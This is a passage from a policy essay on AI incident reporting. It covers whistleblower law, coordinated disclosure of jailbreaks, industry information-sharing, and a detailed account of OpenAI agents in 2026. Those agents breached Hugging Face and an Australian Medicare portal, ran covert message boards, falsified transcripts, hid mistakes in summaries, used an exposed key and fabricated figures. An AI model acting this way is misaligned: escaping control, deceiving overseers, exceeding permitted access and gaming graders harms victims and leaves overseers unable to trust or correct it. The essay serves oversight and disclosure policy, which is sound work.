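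Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July, and the Senate still hadn't begun by early November. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending as of 5 November and that it offers whistleblowers no financial rewards. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

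### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Most employees who can find their company's whistleblowing policy will read it long before they read a statute. In November 2025, OpenAI had a public policy and Anthropic had a non-public one, according to the companies' answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its policy.

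OpenAI employees can take a concern to their managers or other internal contacts, or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour. OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* separates misconduct from AI safety concerns and sets out how the company handles each. The distinction is useful because the payroll incident might involve no misconduct. OpenAI also promises confidentiality and forbids retaliation.

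According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic has three main channels for safety concerns and promises confidentiality so that employees needn't fear retaliation. Anthropic also told the institute which people its policy covers, what technical means it uses to protect their identities, and what protection it gives people who report outside the company.

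The two sets of promises are similar, so the more important difference may be who investigates. Transformer criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In the payroll case, the same lawyers might assess the contractor's complaint while preparing for a lawsuit by the payroll firm. An Anthropic employee choosing among three channels would want to know whether any of them leads to an investigator without that conflict.

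AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and sent its findings to the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. That ranking compares documents, so it can't show whether employees who use the policy keep their jobs.

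Better evidence would be figures on how many reports each channel received and what the company did about them. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI and co-wrote the article on Congress with Sayidali and Ganz, calls publishing such figures "Level 2 transparency". OpenAI hadn't committed to it by December 2025, according to Transformer. The figures would need careful reading, since a channel might receive no reports either because nothing went wrong or because nobody trusted it. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, though as a campaign group it has an interest in finding this.

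### Trade secrets and false alarms

Companies have good reasons to object to a general right to disclose. Transformer mentions executives' fear that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. In the payroll case, the log that shows how the agent got out also contains some trade secrets. An employee can also be wrong. She may see one alarming log without knowing that the server was a dummy, or that a colleague reported the problem the day before.

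These are much better arguments against posting the log online than against sending it to a regulator. A regulator can read a trade secret without publishing it, and can ask the company whether the server was real before anyone else hears about it. "A Right to Warn" accepts part of the companies' argument, saying that public discussion should protect trade secrets. The Senate bill would even help companies protect their secrets, since employees could safely report weak security that might let a competitor or a foreign government steal a model.

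A regulator will still receive many reports that lead nowhere. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. The other tips weren't all false, since a tip can be true without leading to a large penalty, but staff still had to read them. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees do this work, which would mean at least 500 tips per employee each year. They argue that false tips do little harm as long as the office rarely acts on them. That seems right about penalties, but an innocent company may still spend weeks answering questions.

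The companies' argument is weakest when the regulator does nothing. If the contractor reports an intrusion and hears nothing for six months, the Senate bill would still not protect her if she told a journalist, whereas the European directive might. The European approach seems better in this case because it keeps secrets with the authorities as long as they do their job. A source who goes public could still leave out the route the agent took.

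### When a manager expects someone to talk

A good reporting route for insiders can also change what a company does before anyone uses it. If 12 people know about the payroll incident and each has an independent 1% chance of talking, as in the earlier example of leaks, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 11%. If legal protection and a regulator they trust raise each person's chance to 5%, that figure rises to about 46%. If reporting would cost the company $50 million, the concealment penalty needed to make reporting cheaper than concealment then falls from about $390 million to about $59 million.

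The regulator also has to notice the tip. If it overlooks half the tips it receives, the chance of discovery is only about 26%. And the 12 people don't really decide independently. They may all trust the same manager's assurance that the company has dealt with the problem, or one person's decision to report may encourage the rest.

Keeping the investigation small would still help a manager who wants to hide the incident. If only the three people who were on shift investigate, the chance of discovery drops back to about 14%, even with the better protection. But those three would have to find out what the agent did, repair the filter and keep the next test safe without telling their colleagues why the filter needed repairing.

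## Findings too dangerous to publish

When a company says that part of an incident report is too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't tell whether this is true or an excuse without seeing what the company left out.

### How long a finding stays dangerous

Publishing an unpatched flaw in widely used software can expose every company that runs it to attack, but most of the danger passes once customers have installed an update.

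A jailbreak, meaning a way past a model's safeguards, can stay dangerous for a long time. People with no technical skill can copy the wording of one that works, and if the developer blocks that wording, a slightly different version may still get through.

Knowledge relevant to weapons is more dangerous to publish than a flaw in a model, because fixing the model does not make the knowledge harmless. If a model gives someone real help with a biological weapon, the developer can change the model, but the answer remains just as useful to that person. Officials need to know that this happened and how much the answer helped, but hardly anyone needs to read the answer.

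Even possessing the evidence may be illegal in some cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of children, whether real or generated by a model. The paper's reporting form asks about such material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

Keeping a flaw secret prevents outside researchers from checking the repair, and it prevents companies that build products on the model from adding their own defences. Secrecy also achieves little if attackers already know the method. People post many jailbreaks on social media, so whoever receives a report needs to know whether the method is already public. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only two include a question about this, Google's and the one run by CERT, a security coordination group at Carnegie Mellon University.

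### Notice, repair and publication

The software industry has a standard way to handle dangerous findings, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually works like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and privately tells the software's maker how to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two agree on a publication date, say 90 days away. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT can tell them all and arrange a common date.
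3. The maker repairs the flaw, releases an update and urges customers to install it.
4. The researcher publishes the details on the agreed date, often even if the maker hasn't finished.

Without a deadline for publication, the maker could say for years that the flaw is too dangerous to discuss and never repair it. The researcher may allow more time if the repair is nearly ready, or publish early if attackers are already using the flaw.

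Flaws in AI systems may never be fully fixed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and companies accepted them as vulnerabilities in only three of those cases. Google explained that fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI excluded some model problems because they "cannot be fixed directly".

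It can also be hard to tell whether a fix is good enough. Suppose a jailbreak works in 40 attempts out of 100, and a new filter reduces this to two. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times still has an 87% chance of getting through at least once, so a researcher who published the jailbreak at the disclosure deadline would be releasing a working attack.

The other difference is that one jailbreak may work on many companies' models. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. The first developer to repair its model and publish the details could therefore expose the others that share the flaw. And a developer that has let people download its model can't repair the copies they already have, however long publication is delayed.

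A single date for publishing everything therefore works badly for AI, but having no date would bring back the endless delays. One compromise is to set a date on which the developer must publish whatever has become safe and again justify withholding the rest.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

Some frontier developers already warn one another in private. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

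- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data;
- threats, such as people trying to get into a model without permission, and the methods they use; and
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

An agent's escape from a test could fall into the last category, but a member doesn't have to share it. According to the Forum's May 2026 issue brief, the participating companies are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information they receive only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents.

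Little is known about how they have used the agreement. While the agreement was still being developed, the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to produce test data and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

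Members have also used the exchange to protect their business. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information about rivals who train cheaper models on American models' answers. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies consider the copies a security risk because they may lack safeguards, but the copies also take their customers. People familiar with the effort said uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, was limiting what the companies shared.

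The agreement originally covered only the Forum's members. That leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, as well as governments, outside researchers and the companies that build products on members' models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on it. Until it succeeds, a report of a jailbreak that works on every company's model may reach only six of those companies.

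### Do reporting duties discourage warnings?

In its issue brief, the Forum warns that reporting laws could make such exchanges less useful. It wants companies to report to the government only when an event meets a precise threshold, and to use voluntary channels for near misses and other early signs of trouble. It argues that officials will struggle to find the serious events if a law requires reports of too many, and that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report.

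The severity of that second problem depends on how a legislature writes the law. Suppose one developer finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model, and the law requires a report from any company that learns of a flaw in its own model. The warning then creates a legal duty for the rival, whose lawyers may prefer not to receive any more. But if the first developer has to report the jailbreak to the government anyway, warning its rivals too adds little to its burden. A legislature could protect these exchanges by requiring companies to report any harm that follows a warning from another company, but not the warning alone.

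The Forum gives no figures on how often a reporting duty has stopped a warning, and its members are among the companies that would have to report. Still, people outside the industry share the concern. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) want much more reporting than exists now, but concede that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with product risks.

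A stronger objection to relying on the exchange is that outsiders can't check it. The Forum's update doesn't give the number of warnings, their dates or an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. The Future of Life Institute had already called the details of how the agreement is used "unclear". Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, but developers may rarely share them or may do so in secret. If all six companies agreed to keep quiet about a weakness they shared, the public couldn't tell. There is no sign that they have done so.

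The same objection could soon apply to another body. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up a safety standards organisation without government oversight, possibly by the end of the year.

The Forum could answer much of this without revealing any sensitive finding. It could publish the number of warnings each quarter and how long members typically took to act on them. An outside auditor could read a sample of the warnings and confirm the figures.

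### What outside researchers asked for

Many researchers who find flaws don't work for a developer and can't use the Forum's exchange. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel announced *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors who wanted to make reporting safer and easier for these outside researchers. A researcher would fill in a standard report that covers the system, the time, the policies the flaw violates and the steps for reproducing it. If the flaw is a bad answer that appears only sometimes, the researcher should also state how often.

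The paper also proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Many developers' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which a careful test may require. The paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone who could help repair the flaw. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

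Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. Piao and colleagues found that by August 2025, 48 of the 264 companies they studied had disclosure policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. About two-thirds of those policies promised researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the policies that didn't mention AI. But 36% of all the companies had no public way to report a flaw. Some of the policies are older than the proposal, so these figures don't show how much it influenced developers.

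Of the three developers in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, and Google and OpenAI don't. FLARE-AI, the reporting system they built with advice from all three companies, does part of the proposed center's job by sending one report to many recipients. But the researcher still decides who gets the report, and FLARE-AI has no authority to make the recipients agree on a date. It doesn't keep copies of reports, partly because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

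### Different details for different readers

Kolt and colleagues had earlier suggested that frontier developers give governments the fullest information, including how they train their models. Other developers and independent experts would learn about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not about a model's design or training data. A developer could remove its name from the version its competitors receive, while the government would still know who sent it. It might disclose dangerous capabilities only to certain government agencies.

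Under their plan, only developers that contribute information would receive any. This gives companies a reason to join, but it's a bad rule for urgent repairs. If a jailbreak works on a non-contributing company's model, its users are still at risk, and so is anyone they might harm. It would be better to send repair notices to every developer whose model has the flaw, provided the developer can keep the notices secure, and reserve the more general research for contributors.

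The plan also has no version for the public, although the public has the most use for some of the facts. A hypothetical incident shows how a developer could add one.

### One incident, three versions

Suppose a developer supplies the model behind a homework app. On 2 March, a researcher emails the developer about a jailbreak, but nobody reads her message. On 6 April, someone uses the same jailbreak in the app to get instructions for making a dangerous substance. The developer's software flags the conversation at once, but nobody reviews the alert for nine days because two of the three reviewers are on leave. By then, three accounts have had 14 such conversations. The developer closes the accounts on 15 April and adds a filter on 17 April that reduces the jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 2%. It also finds that the jailbreak works on two other developers' models.

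On 18 April, the developer sends the authority the full report, which contains the complete conversations, the account details, the test results, the names of the other two developers and the researcher's email. It also explains why the alert was delayed. The instructions for making the substance go in a separate file that only the authority's weapons specialists can open. The other officials don't need the instructions to judge the delay.

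**The repair notice.** On 20 April, the developer writes to other developers through the authority:

> A jailbreak that works on our model also works on at least two others. The attached test uses it to request harmless things that our model should refuse, such as the answers to a mock exam. We also attach our filter, which cut the success rate from 40% to 2%. Please tell the authority by 20 May whether the jailbreak works on your models. We plan to publish the method on 19 July.

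This gives engineers enough to test and repair their models without the users' names or the dangerous answers. The authority could remove the developer's name, but that would achieve little because the developer names itself in public two weeks later.

**The public account.** On 4 May, the developer publishes this:

> In April, the holders of three accounts used a jailbreak to get instructions for making a dangerous substance from our model. They did this in 14 conversations over nine days. Our software flagged the first one, but we didn't read the alert until 15 April. A researcher had warned us on 2 March, and we missed her email. We have closed the accounts and given the details to the authority. Our new filter stops most attempts but not all. Other developers' models have the same weakness, and we have sent those developers a test and a filter. We will publish the method on 19 July, unless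 the authority agrees to a delay and explains why. We will never publish the instructions.

The company would probably most like to leave out the missed email and the nine-day wait. Disclosing them wouldn't help anyone misuse a model, and they matter a great deal to the public, because a reviewer who had read the first alert promptly could have prevented most of the other 13 conversations.

Some facts are both embarrassing and dangerous to publish. If attackers knew that only one reviewer was at work, they might hurry to use the model before the others came back. The company can therefore tell the public about the delay now and give the reason once it has enough staff. Publishing the exact success rate might encourage people to keep trying, so the company says publicly only that some attempts still work. It can withhold the names of the other two developers until they have repaired their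 models.

For each deletion, the company should have to say who could misuse the information, how, and what would make it safe to release. A good answer would be that someone could copy the jailbreak until the other developers install a filter. It isn't enough to say that customers might lose confidence in the company, because that is a harm to the company and the customers may be right.

### Who should decide

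As Accascina argued about SAFE, the company involved shouldn't be the only judge of what is safe to publish. Competitors are also poor judges, since each may want more time to fix its own models. A researcher who finds a jailbreak has less reason to protect any company, but she may not know how many models it works on or how close the companies are to fixing it.

The developer should therefore propose what to withhold, and a public authority should decide after hearing from the researcher and the other developers. The authority would need good security, technical skill, the power to act, and independence, which Kolt and colleagues ask of any government body that receives such reports. They admit that governments will need time to develop these qualities. Until then, the authority could ask independent experts to review the deletions. This review would still be useful later, because a government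 may have its own reasons for secrecy, for example if its intelligence agencies could use the flaw.

The rules also have to say what happens if the authority never answers. For an ordinary software flaw, the details should be published on the planned date, as they often are now. Instructions for a weapon should stay secret whatever the date. For a jailbreak, the developer could publish a general description on 19 July and withhold the exact wording for another 90 days, after which it would have to ask again. The researcher should be able to publish the same description on that date without being sued, so that the developer can't keep the method secret by missing its own deadline.

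## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and in Australia's Medicare portal

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing its models, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and disclosed it publicly before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Australian government learned of the other breach from OpenAI, 84 days after it happened.

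| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 19–20 July | August |
| OpenAI tells the affected party | 20 or 21 July | 10 September |
| OpenAI tells a government | The EU's AI Office (no date in OpenAI's timeline) | 10 September, in the same email |
| First public account | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 23 September, by the prime minister |
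| OpenAI's public account | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August | 28 September |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal system. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board of this kind and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared system. Security staff opened an incident the next day and later rebuilt the system, but those leading the response didn't know about the message board. The rebuild happened to erase it, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

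By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face and took some private data and credentials. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and published its account on 16 July, before anyone had identified the agents as OpenAI's. On 19 July an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led the company to the agents, and the next day it connected them with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

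Hugging Face's early announcement probably helped, because OpenAI's investigators had a public account to compare with their logs. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. That timing can't be right, because OpenAI's public disclosure came only ten days after the break-in. But OpenAI is the only source for the claim that its own alarm led it to the agents.

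OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. At the time, it monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. Better monitoring wouldn't have prevented the failure in May, when people at OpenAI saw the message board but the news didn't reach the colleagues who needed it.

### The email to Australia

An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI found out in August, while searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a publicly available government address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach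 of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers to a task and saw no personal health records or other sensitive data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for how it had responded.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at the company in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

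The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, such as which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether the agents tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first message boards in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which went on until 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

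They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the model that had led the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The published report would have been much weaker if OpenAI had refused to share more, and nothing in the terms they describe required OpenAI to do so.

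Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data in an early draft, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

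OpenAI could delete anything from the published report that wasn't already public, except the general terms of the investigation. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had deleted anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. They wrote that it hadn't. This arrangement is useful because readers can learn that something important is missing without learning what it is. But the assurance covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, and OpenAI may have deleted information that matters to a reader with a different question.

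The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this influenced some of their edits and deletions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, anyone who needs a company's invitation has a reason to go easy on the company, which the NTSB doesn't have when it investigates an air crash.

Even under these terms, the investigators described a larger and stranger incident than OpenAI had in July. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had first indicated that the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they had got them. The agents seem to have attacked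 mainly to find out how the grading worked. WYSO adds that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators can't rule out having missed better ones. A regulator that collects logs after an AI incident would therefore have to check for changes made by the agent as well as by the company.

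OpenAI published its own report the same day, drawing partly on the investigators' work, so it's hard to tell how much it would have disclosed without them. The attack on OpenAI's own systems got less scrutiny, although several researchers told NPR that it worried them more than the attack on Hugging Face. According to the NPR story, which WYSO carried, OpenAI involved no external investigators in that part. OpenAI does say that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped validate its understanding of the incident.

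### Messages on a German wiki

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

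According to a footnote in the METR report, several OpenAI researchers had told the investigators that the models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. A careful reader could therefore have learned about this tendency, but not about the wiki, nine days before the Nightingale Collective's report.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) mentions an independent laboratory's earlier discovery that, as early as March, agents that couldn't get data in the ordinary way were probing public data providers for weaknesses. That sounds a lot like the Medicare breach. The agents' developer may not have known about the probes, since OpenAI took at least six weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records.

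Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, told NPR that the public relies on developers to investigate such incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers were doing neither. The wiki incident supports his claim about reporting. The evidence on thoroughness is more mixed, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old data. Outsiders could find the wiki posts because the agents had left them on a public website, but would have had little chance of noticing one agent reading files on a government server.

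### Fifty petabytes

OpenAI has given two reasons for telling Australia so late, one of which is the amount of data it had to search. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in October that the search covered 50 petabytes, with AI flagging material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. This explains well why OpenAI didn't find the breach until August, but not why it didn't tell Australia until 10 September.

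The other reason is that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first. Fischer and Presta put this delay at a month. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Neither reason explains why the company wrote to a public mailbox when it had a month to find out whom to call.

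### How sure should a company be?

There is a good case for checking before emailing an agency. A search that uses AI to flag suspicious records will probably produce false alarms, and an agency that receives several may stop taking the emails seriously or close a service that people need. Early accounts are also often wrong. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack was incomplete, and the METR investigators substantially revised their report each time they got more data.

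The case for early notice is that the affected party can close the security hole, look for other intruders and save its own records, which the developer can't do. If the Medicare portal deleted its logs after 60 days, for example, the logs from 18 June would have been gone by 17 August, and even a perfect report in September would have come too late to save them.

How sure a company should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a suspected break-in is real, D the cost to the affected party of hearing late about a real one, and F the cost to it of a false alarm. Immediate notice is better on average if

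pD > (1 − p)F

Suppose that waiting a month would cost an agency $100,000 if the break-in is real, and that a false alarm would waste $10,000 of its staff's time. If there is a 30% chance that the break-in is real, waiting costs $30,000 on average and immediate notice costs $7,000. With these figures, the company should notify the agency immediately if the chance is above about 9%, a much lower standard than being "confident".

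The agency bears these consequences, but the company decides when to report. The company has its own reasons to wait, because a false alarm makes it look careless and a correct report may start an official inquiry. It will therefore tend to want more certainty than the agency would, which is an argument for letting governments decide how sure a developer must be before telling them.

Most of the conflict disappears if the company sends two messages. In August, OpenAI could have telephoned the agency that runs the portal and then sent something like this:

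> One of our AI agents appears to have opened non-public files on your Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. We don't yet know which files, or whether it copied any. Please save your logs from June. The engineer named below will answer your calls at any hour. We will write again in seven days, even if we have learned nothing new.

A full report could follow weeks later. The fixed date for the next message matters because without it a company could send three vague sentences and consider its duty done. The first message also has to be clearly provisional, so that nobody treats an early guess as a finding. Lawyers may still object to putting that message in writing, as they do after data breaches, but it contains little more than facts the agency could find in its own logs.

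The public could also get information in two stages. According to The Decoder, METR similarly suggested that narrower first investigations could give people the basic facts sooner. A deeper investigation into why the agents misbehaved would take longer, because outsiders would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

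On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six incidents. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Previously, OpenAI had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had included them in the documents that accompany a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company calling this practice "ad hoc".

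In the six incidents,

- an unreleased model inserted instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, telling itself to disregard its normal limits;
- versions of GPT-5.6 Sol altered their summaries during training to hide mistakes or misbehaviour;
- a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures, and then made the figures up;
- a model that had worked out an answer about lakes uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source;
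- models used a software repository as a message board; and
- agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through a public website.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered both the access-key and the lake incidents on 25 May, 114 days before publishing them. The lake incident seems to date from October 2025, when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model uploaded a file in order to cite it.

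Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident, and senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate it further. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three publication tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no deadline for complex cases, which include those where it may have to notify someone outside the company.

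This would be a clear improvement for the simple cases. Suppose an employee had flagged the message board on 26 May, and OpenAI had decided it needed only a minor investigation. The target for publication would have been 11 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Publication wouldn't have stopped the agents, but the security staff who rebuilt the system in July would probably have known what to look for.

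But the framework is weakest where outsiders have most at stake. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says it would have put the Hugging Face attack on the slow track. The Medicare breach would presumably have gone there too, since it also involved an outside organisation. The framework could therefore require OpenAI to publish within six days when an agent misleads its user about lakes, but set no deadline when an agent breaks into a government portal. There may be good reasons to delay publishing a break-in, but they don't apply to telling the victim. The framework would be much better with a separate, very short deadline for notifying victims.

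OpenAI's staff also choose the track. A manager who wants more time can classify a case as complex, often accurately. The targets are voluntary, so the only penalty for missing one is some damage to the company's reputation. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until then, it could publish the number of cases on each track and the age of the oldest case. These figures wouldn't show how often models misbehave, and OpenAI warns that its six reports don't either, but they would show whether difficult cases were accumulating on the slow track.

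### Letting the victim choose

OpenAI is still searching its old records. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the search goes back to November 2025, so OpenAI may well find more victims. Lehane says OpenAI lets each affected organisation decide whether to be named publicly. If an organisation declines, OpenAI publishes a general account of what it found and did.

This protects organisations that did nothing to attract the attention and may want privacy for the same reasons as the payroll firm. A company may also be more willing to share its logs with OpenAI if it knows it can stay anonymous.

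Anonymity benefits OpenAI too. If Australia had asked to stay anonymous, OpenAI could have truthfully written that an agent had opened some non-public statistics on a government website but had seen no health records, and that OpenAI had informed the government. The public would not have learned about the month's delay or the public mailbox. Australians know about them because their prime minister was angry enough to complain in public.

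The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack already have gaps of this kind. METR left out the names of outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. Both METR and OpenAI name Modal, a cloud company, because agents took over computing space that one of its customers had rented, but neither names the customer. METR says the agents didn't compromise Modal's own systems. METR's investigation also didn't cover whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

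If a report doesn't name the affected organisation, people whose data an agent copied may not realise that the report is about them. Anonymity is also harder to justify for a government agency, which might prefer it because its own security was poor. Citizens have a claim to know about the poor security, at least once the agency has fixed it.

Under a better rule, OpenAI would give a regulator the names of all the affected organisations and notify anyone whose personal data an agent had taken. It would also publish the dates of the break-in, discovery and notice for each case, without the organisation's name. These dates would seldom identify a victim, but they would show how long OpenAI had waited to give notice.

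### What governments have asked for

On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Lehane replied for OpenAI two days later, promising that the company would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

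The promise depends almost entirely on the word "confident", because OpenAI could take a month to become confident, as it did with Australia, and still keep it. Nine days earlier, Kwon had told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify the relevant parties immediately and send them regular updates, which sounds closer to what Singapore wanted. A government could settle this by starting the notification period when an employee first confirms that a flagged record appears to show an agent inside someone else's system, even if the employee doesn't yet know what the agent took or why.

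Australia has set up a task force to investigate the breaches and is considering new rules. OpenAI is working with the government on recommendations for formal reporting protocols, and Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore in October that includes technical exchanges on incident response. None of this had produced a binding deadline by mid-October, and on 30 November Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

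Lehane would like common international standards, partly because some governments want OpenAI to do a deep analysis before contacting them, while others want to know at once. Two-stage notice would suit both, since a government that prefers the analysis can wait for the second message. Each government would also have to give developers an emergency contact and make sure somebody answers.

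## Anthropic and Google: two ways in which incidents became public

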